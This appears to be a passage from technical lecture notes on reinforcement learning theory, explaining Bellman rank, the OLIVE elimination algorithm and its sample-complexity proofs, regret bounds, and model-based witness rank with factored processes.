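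The opposite happens when the dynamics have a bottleneck. In a contextual bandit, an episode has a single step and the roll-in policy does not affect which context appears, so all rows of the V-type matrix are the same and its rank is at most 1. The rows of the Q-type matrix can differ, because the roll-in policy's action depends on the context. Suppose there are n equally likely images, the agent can press a button or do nothing, and the reward is always 0. Candidate j predicts 1 for pressing the button at image j and 0 for everything else, and its policy presses only at image j. Its Q-type error is 1/n under its own policy and 0 under the other candidates' policies, so the matrix has rank n. The grid world has the same problem, because the roll-in policy's action can depend on details of the image that the robot's cell does not determine.

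Block MDPs, reactive problems and low-rank transitions with unknown features need the V-type Bellman rank, while problems with linear completeness need the Q-type. The Q-type rank is also low when Q⋆ and the optimal state value V⋆ are both linear in known features, provided the function class is suitably restricted. Either type works in a linear MDP, where transitions and rewards are linear in known features, because the transitions have low rank and linear completeness holds.

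If the Q-type and V-type Bellman ranks are equal, the Q-type needs fewer samples, because the V-type's uniformly random action multiplies the size of each elimination batch by K, the number of actions.

In the tabular case, however, the Q-type does not remove the factor of K from the batch size. The batch size is proportional to the rank, and Jamieson bounds the Q-type rank by the number of states times K, since the policy vector must now list the probability of each state-action pair.

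### Other environments with a low rank

Most of the following bounds for these and several other environments come from Jiang and colleagues. The bound for sparse linear models comes from Brantley and Kakade.

| Environment | Candidates | Type | Rank at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Any | V | Number of states |
| Low-rank transitions | Any | V | Number of hidden factors |
| Block MDP | Any | V | Number of hidden states |
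| Partially observed, few hidden states | Reactive | V | Number of hidden states |
| Partially observed, O observations and C reward levels | Reactive | V | O² · C · K |
| Predictive state representation of rank L | Reactive | V | L · K |
| Linear quadratic regulator, d state variables | Linear policies, quadratic values | V | d² + 1 |
| Sparse linear MDP, s relevant features | Linear in s features | V | s |
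| Linear Bellman completeness, d features | Linear | Q | d |
| Contextual bandit | Any | V | 1 |

The bound of O² · C · K applies to the opposite case from the grid world, where there are many hidden states but few observations. The error of a reactive candidate depends only on the current observation, the action, the reward and the next observation, and the policy vector lists the probability of each combination of these. With 10 observations, two reward levels and four actions, there are 800 combinations, regardless of the number of hidden states.

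A predictive state representation describes a partially observed system without hidden states, summarising the past by the probabilities of certain future events, such as seeing a door after turning left. The rank L is the number of such probabilities needed to calculate all the others. The summary describes the situation before the last action of the roll-in, so the policy vector has K blocks of L entries, one block for each action. The proof puts the L probabilities in the block for that last action and zeros in the rest. Every problem with finitely many hidden states has such a representation, with L at most the number of hidden states, but the direct bound for these problems is smaller by a factor of K.

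In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering, the state x is a list of d real numbers, such as positions and speeds. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. If a policy is linear and its candidate value function is quadratic, the candidate's mean error in state x is also quadratic in x. The average of this error under a roll-in policy depends only on a constant and the averages of the d² products of pairs of state variables, so the Bellman rank is at most d² + 1. The norm parameter ζ can be exponential in H here, but the bounds depend only on its logarithm.

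OLIVE still cannot solve this problem without modification. The actions are continuous, so a random action would match the candidate's with probability zero, and a bound proportional to the number of actions K is infinite. Jiang and colleagues leave an adaptation to future work.

In a sparse linear MDP, the designer supplies a very long list of D features without knowing which s of them matter for the dynamics. The transitions pass through a bottleneck of s dimensions, so the V-type rank is at most s, compared with the general bound of D for linear functions. The function class has to include every possible choice of s features, but this adds little to the logarithm of its size. For example, there are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose 10 features from a million, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 123.

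### When the rank is large

A large rank means that the agent may need many different roll-in policies, because the results under some do not determine the results under others. In the tree from the first section, with two actions and 30 steps, the agent takes its last action at one of 2^29 nodes. The candidate for a wrong leaf q predicts an extra ε at the node just above q, but its policy does not receive it there. At any other ordinary node, the candidate correctly predicts 1/2. The rank at the last step is therefore 2^29, or about 537 million, which is the largest rank possible with that many states.

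However, a small rank alone does not make learning easy. The combination lock has only two hidden states per step, so its rank is at most 2 for reactive candidates, yet learning it takes on the order of K^H/ε² episodes. This is consistent with OLIVE's guarantee, which is relative to the best valid candidate. Before the last action, the agent sees the same observation in the good state and the bad one, so a reactive candidate must predict the same reward in both. For a candidate with the right combination, the true values are 1/2 + ε and 1/2, so its average error is nonzero in at least one of the two states, and it is not valid if the class has policies that reach both. Candidates that depend on the full record of actions can predict both values correctly, but then every sequence of actions leads to a different context, and the rank can be as large as in the tree.

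A large rank also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. In the rooms example, the V-type rank is N, but the Q-type rank is only 3. In factored processes, whose state consists of many variables that each depend on only a few others, the Bellman rank can be exponential even though a different elimination algorithm learns these processes efficiently.

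## How the rank bounds the loss and the number of episodes

When OLIVE follows a poor policy, the candidate value function behind that policy must have a large average Bellman error at some step. If the Bellman rank is small, this can happen only a limited number of times, so OLIVE stops after few rounds.

### From prediction to loss

Let V_f be the total reward that candidate f predicts at the start of an episode, averaged over first contexts, and let V^π be what policy π actually earns. Jiang and colleagues prove that

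V_f − V^(π_f) = ℰ(f, π_f, 1) + ℰ(f, π_f, 2) + … + ℰ(f, π_f, H)

All the errors on the right use f's own policy as the roll-in, so they are averages over the same episodes and we can add them inside a single average. The intermediate predictions then cancel, as in OLIVE's stopping test, leaving only the first prediction minus the rewards.

Suppose the commuter's overoptimistic candidate values walking to the bus stop at 0.95 and waiting there at 1. Its error at step 1 is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, because walking earns no reward. Its error at step 2 is 0.45, as before. The sum is 0.40, which is the predicted 0.95 minus the 0.55 that its policy earns.

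Many earlier results also bound a greedy policy's loss using Bellman errors, but they compare the policy with the optimal one and use the largest error in any state. These bounds are often loose. The identity above is exact because it compares a policy's value only with the value its own candidate function predicts.

Optimism connects this to the best policy. If Q⋆ is still among the survivors, the candidate fₜ with the highest prediction predicts at least V⋆, the value of the optimal policy. Therefore

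V⋆ − V^(πₜ) ≤ V_fₜ − V^(πₜ) = sum of fₜ's errors on its own roll-in

The commuter's best policy earns 0.75, so she loses 0.20 a day by following the overoptimistic candidate, which is within the limit of 0.40. The agent can't measure this loss because it doesn't know V⋆, but it can measure the limit by running the policy. If the class does not contain Q⋆, the same argument works with the best valid candidate in place of Q⋆. All of that candidate's errors are zero, so by the identity it predicts exactly what its policy earns.

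If a policy loses more than ε, its candidate's error therefore exceeds ε/H at one or more steps, and the agent knows a step at which the candidate is wrong.

### Counting directions

Suppose first that the agent can measure every error exactly and eliminates every candidate with a nonzero error. Consider only the failed rounds in which it tests step h. By the factorisation from the previous section, the error of f under the roll-in policy of g is the inner product of νₕ(g) and ξₕ(f), two vectors with M entries.

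After a failed round at step h, every survivor's ξ vector is orthogonal to the ν vector of the policy that the agent followed. The next time a round fails at step h, the agent has followed a survivor fₜ whose ξ vector has a zero inner product with all the earlier ν vectors but a nonzero one with the ν vector of its own policy. If that new ν vector were a weighted sum of the earlier ones, this inner product would also be zero, so each failed round at step h adds a linearly independent ν vector. An M-dimensional space contains at most M linearly independent vectors, so there can be at most M failed rounds per step and MH in total, however many candidates there are.

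In the task with states A and B, the ν vectors at step 2 are (1, 0) for policies that reach A and (0, 1) for policies that reach B. The agent finished after one failed round for each vector. Even with a million candidates of any kind, it would need at most three failed rounds, two at step 2 and one at step 1, which has only one starting state.

Once the agent's roll-in policies cover M independent directions at a step, every remaining value function has zero average Bellman error at that step under all roll-in policies in the class, including those the agent has never followed. The agent can stop as soon as the value predicted by the most optimistic remaining function matches the return of its greedy policy, even if many others remain, so it does not have to find Q⋆.

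### The ellipsoid argument

With sampling error, counting linearly independent directions is an unreliable way to measure progress. Two directions can be independent but almost parallel, so noisy data along the second may add very little information. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a volume instead of the number of directions.

OLIVE eliminates a candidate if its estimated error exceeds φ, and every estimate is within φ of the true error. So after a failed round, the survivors' true errors are at most 2φ. The candidate the agent followed had a true error of at least 6√M·φ.

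When M = 1, ν and ξ are single numbers. Before the round, some survivor's product with ν was at least 6φ, and afterwards no survivor's product exceeds 2φ. The round therefore shrinks the range of possible ξ values to at most a third of its width, so only a few such rounds can occur before all the errors are too small to matter.

In M dimensions, each failed round confines the survivors' ξ vectors to a slab between two parallel planes. The new ellipsoid is the smallest one containing the part of the old ellipsoid inside the slab. The slab is at most 2φ/(6√M·φ) = 1/(3√M) as wide as the old ellipsoid in the direction of the cut. The new ellipsoid is thinner in that direction and somewhat longer in the others. Its volume is at most 3/5 of the old one's, by a formula adapted from Todd's work on ellipsoids.

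The factor √M is needed because a cut that leaves a wider slab might not shrink the enclosing ellipsoid. For example, suppose a disc of radius 1, so M = 2, is cut down to the points within 1/√2 of its vertical axis. The remaining region contains the corners of the largest square that fits in the disc, and the smallest ellipse around that square is the disc itself. In M dimensions, the enclosing ellipsoid shrinks only if the slab's relative width is below 1/√M, so the agent's threshold has to shrink as M grows.

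The volume cannot shrink forever. The ξ vectors start inside a ball whose radius is the length of the longest one. A ξ vector shorter than 2φ divided by the length of the longest ν has an error of at most 2φ under every roll-in, so no round ever cuts it off. Since the two greatest lengths multiply to at most ζ, the volume never falls below (2φ/ζ)^M times its starting value. The number of failed rounds at step h is therefore at most

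M · ln(ζ/(2φ)) / ln(5/3)

For the robot in a grid of 100 cells, with H = 30, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 20, the limit is about 2,500 rounds per step. Without noise, it would be 100. The ellipsoids appear only in the proof, and the agent never calculates them. Jiang and colleagues compare the reasoning to the ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm for linear programming.

### The log-determinant argument

In a 2026 course, Jamieson uses determinants to prove a similar result for his version of the algorithm, which keeps a candidate eligible only while its sum of squared estimated errors stays within a limit. If the algorithm runs for R rounds and every estimate is within γ of the true error, the sum for Q⋆ grows by at most γ² per round, so a limit of Rγ² keeps Q⋆ eligible throughout.

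For each step, the proof collects the roll-in directions so far in an M × M matrix:

Λₜ = λI + Σ ν(fᵢ)ν(fᵢ)ᵀ, summed over rounds i before t

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes Λₜ invertible even before the agent has tried M directions. If fₜ is still eligible, its errors in earlier rounds were small, so ξ(fₜ)ᵀΛₜξ(fₜ) is at most λB² + 4Rγ², where B is the greatest length of any ξ vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its error in the new round:

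|ℰ(fₜ, πₜ, h)| ≤ √(ν(fₜ)ᵀΛₜ⁻¹ν(fₜ)) · √(ξ(fₜ)ᵀΛₜξ(fₜ))

The first factor measures how new the roll-in is. If M = 1 and λ is negligible, and the agent keeps using the same ν, the quantity under the first root is 1 in the second round, 1/2 in the third and 1/3 in the fourth.

Each round multiplies the determinant of Λₜ by 1 plus that quantity. The ν vectors have bounded length, so the logarithm of the determinant can grow by only about M times a logarithmic factor over all R rounds. If R is about HM times a logarithmic factor, this quantity must be small at all H steps in at least one round. In that round, the errors of fₜ add up to at most about γ√(MH³), ignoring logarithmic factors, and by optimism the policy of fₜ loses no more than that.

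The two proofs are closely related. The vectors with ξᵀΛₜξ below a fixed limit form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of Λₜ. Jiang and colleagues show that every failed round reduces this volume by a fixed fraction, while Jamieson shows that the average round cannot increase the determinant by much.

### Assembling the main theorem

With φ = ε/(12H√M), the limit on failed rounds over all H steps becomes HM·ln(6H√M·ζ/ε)/ln(5/3). Multiplying this by the size of an elimination batch gives the main theorem of Jiang and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, OLIVE returns a policy within ε of the best valid candidate's after a number of episodes of order

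M²H³K · log(Nζ/δ) / ε²

This leaves out logarithmic factors in M, H, K and 1/ε. The factors come from different steps of the argument:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| M · H | There are up to about M failed rounds at each of the H steps |
| H² | A loss of ε can be spread over H steps, so the agent must detect errors of about ε/H |
| M | The ellipsoid argument needs a threshold smaller by √M |
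| K | The agent takes a random action at the tested step |
| log(N/δ) | Each batch must give accurate estimates for all N candidates |
| 1/ε² | Halving the sampling error takes four times as many episodes |

The thresholds appear squared because the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. The other two kinds of batch add fewer episodes to the total. The agent estimates the predicted start values only once, which takes about log(N/δ)/ε² episodes. Checking the candidate that the agent follows takes about MH³·log(ζ/δ)/ε² episodes over the whole run, with no factor of K or log N.

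The proof also has to limit the probability that an unrepresentative batch makes the run fail. It assigns a third of the allowed failure probability, δ, to the start values and divides the rest among the later batches. The agent's choice of policy depends on all its earlier data, so reusing that data to test the policy could bias the result. OLIVE therefore collects fresh episodes for every test.

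### How close the bound is to the best possible

Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can use fewer than order MKH/ε² episodes on every problem of rank M. Their proof uses an environment with M states at each step. The agent begins in a waiting state and, at each step there, moves with probability 1/H to one of M − 3 decision states chosen at random. Each decision state has its own best action, unknown to the agent. That action leads to a good state with probability 1/2 + τ, and the others lead there with probability 1/2. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it ends the episode in a good state.

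This amounts to H(M − 3) separate slot machines with K arms each, and the agent learns nothing about one machine by playing another. Finding the best arm of one machine reliably takes at least K/(72τ²) visits, and the agent visits at most one machine per episode. With too few episodes, the agent picks the wrong arm on a fixed share of the machines and loses at least τ/48. Setting τ = 48ε gives the bound.

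OLIVE's bound is larger by a factor of M·H²·log N. In a small environment, OLIVE needs candidates for every table of actions and values, so log N is roughly proportional to MH and the gap is wider than it looks. Methods that record each state in a table do much better there, but they cannot handle camera images, where OLIVE's bound still applies.

In a contextual bandit, M and H are both 1 and the bound becomes K·log(N/δ)/ε². This is the optimal rate, so any bound for the general problem must depend on K and log N. OLIVE's bound grows more slowly with H and 1/ε than the bound for the earlier algorithm for deterministic hidden transitions, but it grows with M² instead of M. GOLF, a later algorithm that assumes completeness, avoids the M² dependence.

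### Why some courses report H⁶

Jamieson's theorem gives M²H⁶·log N/ε² episodes for the Q-type error, with an extra factor of K for the V-type. Most of the difference from H³ comes from how rewards are scaled. He allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total reward in an episode can reach H. Dividing all rewards by H restores the scale used here but turns an accuracy of ε into ε/H, so 1/ε² becomes H²/ε² and H³ becomes H⁵.

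The sixth factor comes from the algorithm and its proof. Jamieson's limit on squared errors applies to every step and covers all of the roughly HM rounds. OLIVE eliminates candidates at a given step only in the rounds where it picked that step for its large error, at most about M of them. Jamieson's limit is therefore more lenient. Candidates with errors about √H times larger can stay eligible, so the batches must be H times as large to compensate. With the same reward scale, OLIVE's bound has a factor of H³ and Jamieson's has H⁴.

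### Unknown rank and infinite classes

OLIVE takes M as an input, but a designer rarely knows it. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the agent run OLIVE with a guess of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. The agent abandons a run if the number of rounds exceeds the limit for that guess.

If the guess is too low, the batch sizes still match the threshold, so OLIVE keeps Q⋆, and optimism still guarantees that any policy it returns is within ε of the best. The only risk is that the run goes on too long, which the limit on rounds prevents. The first guess that is high enough is at most 2M, so the total number of episodes grows only by constant and logarithmic factors. To keep the overall failure probability below δ, run i is allowed a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities sum to δ.

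For infinite classes, log N gives way to a sum of two dimensions, one for the policies and one for the functions that assign a value to each context. Both generalise the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many points a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way:

- The Natarajan dimension of a policy class is the largest number of contexts for which two policies disagree at every one of them and the class can follow either policy at each context independently.
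- The pseudo-dimension of a class of value functions is the largest number of contexts, each with its own threshold, at which the functions can be above or below the thresholds in every combination. For weighted sums of d features it is at most d.

The bound becomes M²H³K²·(d_Π + d_G + log(ζ/δ))/ε², where d_Π and d_G are the two dimensions. The second factor of K appears because the argument based on the low variance of the weighted estimates doesn't carry over directly. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis would remove it.

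### When no candidate is exactly valid

A designer who has to choose the class in advance can hardly expect it to contain an exactly valid function. Jiang and colleagues therefore call a candidate θ-valid if none of its average Bellman errors exceeds θ in absolute value, under any roll-in policy in the class. They also allow the factorisation into ν and ξ to be off by up to η. A modified algorithm, OLIVER, raises the elimination threshold from φ to φ + θ and stops at a larger shortfall. It uses as many episodes as OLIVE, up to the usual factors, and its policy is worse than that of the best θ-valid candidate by at most

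ε + 8H√M·(θ + η)

More data can reduce ε but not the second term, most of which comes from the ellipsoid argument. To avoid eliminating θ-valid candidates, the agent has to leave slabs of half-width 2φ + θ + η. The ellipsoid's volume is then guaranteed to shrink only if the followed candidate's error is at least about 3√M times that half-width. The agent may have to accept errors below this threshold at all H steps. With H = 10, M = 100 and η = 0, a θ of 0.001 raises the permitted loss by as much as 0.8, although the total reward is at most 1.

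Du, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, study a problem where this guarantee is much weaker than it needs to be. The designer supplies d features, and at each step some weighted sum of only s of them is within β of Q⋆ for every state and action. They construct an environment with s = 1, two actions and about log d steps whose Bellman rank is of order d. OLIVE's guarantee there allows a loss of order H√d·β, even though a single feature is enough to approximate Q⋆ at each step. This is only an upper bound from the existing analysis, so OLIVE may return a better policy than the bound suggests.

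Their own algorithm loses at most 2βH, plus terms that the designer can make as small as desired. It keeps a separate list of weight settings for each step. In each round, it works forward from the first step, picking at each step the setting that predicts the most reward over the states its policy reaches there. It then runs the whole policy and discards the settings it used at steps with a large error.

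The algorithm is optimistic at every step, so it does not need the ellipsoid argument. The correct setting overestimates an action's value by at most β, and the setting chosen for the next step predicts, on average, at least the true value minus β. The correct setting's error is therefore at most 2β on any distribution of states, and the agent can safely discard any setting whose error is clearly larger. However, each round eliminates only settings that the agent has followed, so the number of rounds can be as large as the number of settings. That number grows as d^s, which makes the method practical only if very few features matter. OLIVE's episode bound for the rank-d environment grows only as d², up to logarithmic factors.

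Working backwards from the last step would not be a good alternative, because the agent needs accurate estimates for every action to pass reliable values to the step before. Du and colleagues prove that even in a one-step problem with n actions, estimating all their values with error below 2β takes at least 0.9n samples. If the error doubles at each step, it grows exponentially with H.

They also show that a loss of about βH is nearly unavoidable. Their example is a binary tree whose H steps are divided into blocks of C steps. In each block, one secret sequence of actions earns β and every other sequence earns nothing. A single feature that ignores the actions is within β of Q⋆ everywhere, so it satisfies the assumption but contains no information about the secret sequences, and the agent has to search each block by trial and error. Any algorithm that loses less than βH/(2C) with probability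 0.9 needs at least 0.1·C·2^C steps of experience. If H = 40, keeping the loss below β takes over two million steps. With a number of samples polynomial in H, an algorithm can improve on βH by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Limiting the reward lost while learning

The main theorem bounds OLIVE's sample complexity but not its regret. Regret matters when mistakes made during learning do harm, such as a robot breaking things or a commuter repeatedly arriving late.

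One remedy is to run OLIVE for the first T₀ of T episodes and use its final policy for the rest. The agent may lose up to 1 in each of the first T₀ episodes and then loses about 1/√T₀ in each of the others. The best T₀ is about T^(2/3), which gives a regret of the same order. *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to order √T with an algorithm called Adaptive Value-function Elimination (AVE). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants and the other factors.

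One way OLIVE wastes reward is by testing every candidate with the same precision, even one so wrong that a few episodes would be enough to reject it. AVE starts with a rough test and halves the error tolerance ε′ until the candidate fails or ε′ reaches the target accuracy. If a candidate has passed the previous test, each of its errors is at most about ε′, so by optimism its policy loses at most about Hε′ per episode. The next test takes about 1/ε′² episodes, so the total loss during it is at most about H/ε′. Only nearly optimal policies therefore run for many episodes.

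The random action is harder to avoid. If the commuter tosses a coin at the bus stop to decide whether to wait or take a taxi, she earns 0.575 on average instead of 0.75, even if she has chosen the best route. This loss of 0.175 per test day does not shrink as she learns. Measuring Bellman errors to an accuracy of 1/√T takes on the order of T episodes, so the regret would grow in proportion to T.

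AVE instead treats the choice at the tested step as a contextual bandit in which each candidate recommends an action. It first removes candidates whose recommendations look clearly worse than those of the candidate it is following. Then it draws its actions mostly from the remaining candidates' recommendations, with probabilities chosen so that it can estimate each of these candidates' errors with a variance of order K. It also takes completely random actions, but with a small probability that falls as the tests get more precise.

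At the last step this works directly, because the action affects only the immediate reward. At an earlier step, the value of a recommendation also depends on what happens afterwards, and AVE has only the candidate's own prediction of that. So it plays the recommended policies to the end and compares the predictions with the rewards. If they disagree, it repeatedly halves the set of candidates until it finds one with a large error at a later step. It then follows that candidate and eliminates others at the later step. Each such move brings AVE closer to the end of the episode, so the moves must eventually stop.

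AVE may eliminate valid candidates with poor policies, which OLIVE would keep. This is safe because Q⋆ has zero error and also recommends the best actions. Dong and colleagues adapt the ellipsoid argument to tests of varying precision and show that elimination costs at most about M²KH⁴·ln³N/ε in regret, where ε is the target accuracy. The final policy adds about εT. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a regret of order

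MH² · √(K · T · ln³N)

A policy picked at random from those the agent played then has an expected loss of at most ε after about M²H⁴K·ln³N/ε² episodes. This is H·ln²N times OLIVE's bound, but in exchange the agent loses little while it learns.

The result needs somewhat stronger assumptions. The class must contain Q⋆ itself, whereas OLIVE needs only a valid function. It must also contain every function formed by taking one candidate's values at the first step, another's at the second, and so on. Dong and colleagues call this assumption mild, since designers usually choose a separate function for each step anyway. But adding the missing combinations to an existing class can increase both its size and its Bellman rank, and the bound depends on the rank of the enlarged class.

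## Eliminating models instead of value functions: witness rank

From each batch, OLIVE estimates only one number for each candidate value function, its average prediction error. The batch contains much more information, including which states the agent reached. To use this information, *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the candidate value functions with candidate models of the environment. Its algorithm keeps OLIVE's loop but can learn factored processes, even though their Bellman rank can be exponential.

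### Testing a model's predictions

A model f gives, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the reward and the next state. The agent can plan in the model with the backward calculation from the first section, without running real episodes. This yields the optimal value function Q_f, the optimal policy π_f and the reward the model predicts from the start. A class of N models therefore yields at most N candidate value functions. Sun and colleagues assume that the true model is in the class and that the environment is Markov. The Markov assumption loses no generality because a context may include the history.

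If the states are camera images, the agent cannot compare predicted and actual frequencies image by image, because no image appears twice. It compares averages of test functions instead. A test function u assigns a number to each combination of state, action, reward and next state. For example, it might be 1 if the next state shows a bus and −1 if not. The witnessed model misfit is the largest gap that any test function in a given class finds between the model's predictions and real transitions:

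misfit(f, π_g, h) = max over u of E[ u_f(xₕ, aₕ) − u(xₕ, aₕ, rₕ, xₕ₊₁) ]

Here u_f(x, a) is the average of u that model f predicts after action a in state x. The optimal policy π_g of another model g picks the actions before step h, and π_f picks the action at step h. The misfit is therefore V-type, as *GEC* (2022) points out before adding a Q-type version. The word "witnessed" refers to π_g, because a wrong model can look correct until some policy reaches states where its predictions are wrong.

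Suppose the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1. The best test is then 1 wherever the model's probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, so the misfit becomes

E[ Σ | P_f(r, x′ | xₕ, aₕ) − P⋆(r, x′ | xₕ, aₕ) | ]

where P⋆ is the true distribution and the sum runs over all rewards and next states. This is the total variation distance between prediction and reality, averaged over the states that π_g reaches. On this scale it lies between 0 and 2, twice the usual convention.

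For example, suppose one of the commuter's models predicts that a bus is always in sight when she reaches the stop. It also predicts that waiting there gets her to work on time with probability 0.75, whether or not a bus is in sight. The model values both bus-stop states at 0.75, so its average Bellman error at step 1 is zero. In reality a bus is in sight half the time, so the model's misfit at step 1 is |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1.

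The average Bellman error is the result of one such test, in which the test function is the reward plus f's value of the next state. Q_f satisfies the Bellman equation exactly in model f, so f's predicted average for this sum is Q_f(x, a), and the test gives ℰ(f, π_g, h). Sun and colleagues require the misfit to be at least as large as the average Bellman error for every pair of models, a condition they call Bellman domination. The designer can guarantee it by including in the test class the sum for each of the N models. A large Bellman error then implies a large misfit, but a model can have a large misfit and no Bellman error, as the commuter's does at step 1.

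### The elimination loop with models

Each round follows OLIVE's procedure up to the elimination. The agent plans in every surviving model and follows the optimal policy of the model fₜ that predicts the most reward. It stops if the average reward is within ε/2 of the prediction. Otherwise, it finds a step hₜ where the estimated average Bellman error of fₜ is at least ε/(4H) and collects n more episodes with a random action at that step.

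The agent instead uses this batch to estimate the misfit of every surviving model at step hₜ, again weighting by K, and discards each model whose misfit exceeds a threshold φ. It can calculate u_f from the model, so it needs only one real next state for each state it visits.

Estimating the misfit is harder than estimating a Bellman error, because the agent maximizes over test functions after seeing the data. If the class contains every function between −1 and 1 and no image repeats, one of these functions equals −1 on every transition in the batch and 1 on almost all others. Its average is about 1 under the true model but −1 on the batch, so the agent would estimate a misfit of about 2 and discard the true model.

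A finite class of U test functions avoids the problem if the batch is large enough to estimate all N·U averages at once. For larger classes, Sun and colleagues adapt the Scheffé estimator, a method for estimating probability distributions. Before collecting data, the agent considers every combination of a supposed true model, a candidate model and a roll-in policy taken from one of the models. For each combination and each step, it keeps only the test function that best separates the candidate from the supposed true model. Counting their negatives, there are at most 2N³H of these functions. Because the true model is in the class, they include the best test of every wrong model. With a million models and H = 30, the natural logarithm of 2N³H is only about 46.

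### A matrix between two errors

We could define a rank for models by putting the misfits in a matrix, with a row for each roll-in policy and a column for each candidate. Sun and colleagues use a more flexible definition. For each step h, they consider every N × N matrix A that satisfies

κ · ℰ(f, π_g, h) ≤ A(g, f) ≤ misfit(f, π_g, h)

for all pairs of models, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The witness rank W at that step is the lowest rank of any such matrix, and the bounds use the largest W over all steps. As with Bellman rank, the vectors in the factorisation must have bounded length, and the bound enters only through a logarithm.

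If a round fails, the followed model has a true Bellman error of at least ε/(8H) at step hₜ, so by the left inequality its entry in A is at least κε/(8H). A model that survives the round has a true misfit of at most 2φ, so by the right inequality its entry is at most 2φ. With φ = κε/(48H√W), the followed model's entry is at least 6√W·φ. OLIVE's ellipsoid argument uses the same ratio, so it limits the failed rounds to about W per step, times a logarithmic factor, without the agent needing to know A.

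Witness rank is never larger than Bellman rank because the Bellman error matrix is one of the permitted choices of A. With κ = 1, it satisfies the left inequality as an equality and the right one by Bellman domination. So environments with few states, low-rank transitions or reactive candidates have a low witness rank too. At the other extreme, A can be the misfit matrix, whose rank is the number of roll-in policies needed to expose every wrong model. A smaller κ permits more matrices and may lower the rank further, but it also lowers the threshold φ.

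Steier instead calls the two ranks incomparable. This is because Steier's definition of witness rank requires the matrix of discrepancies itself to factorise, and does not allow substituting a lower-rank matrix whose entries are bounded above by the discrepancies.

### How many episodes it takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

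W²H³K · log(N·U/δ) / (κ²ε²)

ignoring other logarithmic factors. The factors of W, H, K and 1/ε² arise in the same way as in OLIVE's bound. The factor 1/κ² is new, and appears because a Bellman error of ε/H guarantees an entry in A of only κε/H. The logarithm contains U because every test function must give an accurate average for every model. With the Scheffé method, U disappears.

If κ = 1, the bound is the same as OLIVE's, with W in place of M and log(N·U) in place of the logarithm of the number of value functions. Several models can share an optimal value function, so a class of models is at least as large as the class of value functions it produces. The model-based bound is therefore better only when the reduction in rank outweighs the increase in the logarithm. If the designer does not know W and κ, a doubling search over both achieves, up to logarithmic factors, the bound for the κ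 that minimises W/κ.

A class that contains the true model does not make learning feasible unless the rank is also low. Sun and colleagues show this with a version of the tree from the first section. Each model in the class has a different best action sequence, and every algorithm needs on the order of K^(H−1)/ε² episodes.

Later algorithms have bounds that depend less strongly on W. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) draws a model at random in each round, favouring models that predict high rewards and assign high probability to past data. For a closely related rank, its bound is of order H²WK·log N/(κ²ε²), which is linear in W. The bound does not include U because the test functions appear only in the analysis. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) also obtains a linear dependence on W, with K² instead of K, by keeping every model under which the data are nearly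 as probable as under the best-fitting model.

### Factored processes

In a factored process, the state is a list of d variables. The next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the current variables, called its parents. For example, a building's state might record the temperature of every room, where each temperature depends on the heating and the adjoining rooms. Thirty variables with four values each have 4^30 states, about 10^18. But if every variable has one parent and there are two actions, 30 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 960 probabilities describe one step. Sun and colleagues make the standard assumption that the designer knows the parents and the rewards, so the agent has to learn only the probabilities.

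The test functions match this structure. Each is a sum of d parts, and each part is 1 or −1 depending on the next value of one variable, its parents' values, the action and the step. The misfit is then the sum of the total variation distances for the individual variables. This sum is at least the total variation distance between the full distributions, so the tests detect every error.

They also make the action at the tested step uniformly random in the definition of the misfit. Even if a model's transitions factor, its optimal policy may depend on all the variables at once. If that policy picked the action, the parents' values would no longer determine which action the agent takes. With random actions, the misfit is an inner product of two vectors:

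- The roll-in vector lists how often each variable's parents take each combination of values, divided by K.
- The candidate vector lists the total variation distance for each variable, each combination of its parents' values and each action.

In the example with 30 variables, both vectors have 30 × 2 × 4 = 240 entries, so the witness rank is at most 240. The random action matches the candidate's action with probability 1/K, so the misfit may be as small as 1/K of the Bellman error, which means κ = 1/K.

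The class of all models with the given parents is infinite, but a grid over the probabilities covers it. With L probabilities in total over all steps, the algorithm needs on the order of d²L³HK²·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial in the length of the description, even though the number of states is exponential.

### A gap of 2^H

No learner that observes states only through candidate values can match this in general. Sun and colleagues prove it with a deterministic factored process that has d variables, two actions and H = d + 2 steps. Each variable takes the value −1, 0, 1 or 2 and has only itself as a parent.

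All variables start at 0. At each of the first d steps, the agent picks −1 or 1, and the next variable records the choice. A secret sequence of d choices then determines the last transition, in which the variables that agree with the secret keep their values and the others change to 2. The reward is 1 if no variable is 2, and 0 otherwise. The class has 2^d models, one for each possible secret.

An agent that sees the variables can solve this after one exploratory episode, for any d. If it picks 1 thirty times and variables 4, 9 and 17 change to 2, it knows exactly those three choices were wrong. In the algorithm, each model's misfit at the last transition is twice the number of variables on which its secret differs from the true one, so a single batch eliminates every wrong model.

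Testing the average Bellman error discards far fewer candidates. Each value function predicts a reward of 1 for its own secret and 0 for every other sequence. When the agent tries a wrong sequence, only the candidate it followed has made a false prediction, because all the others correctly predicted 0. The Bellman error matrix therefore has rank 2^d − 1, which is over a billion for d = 30.

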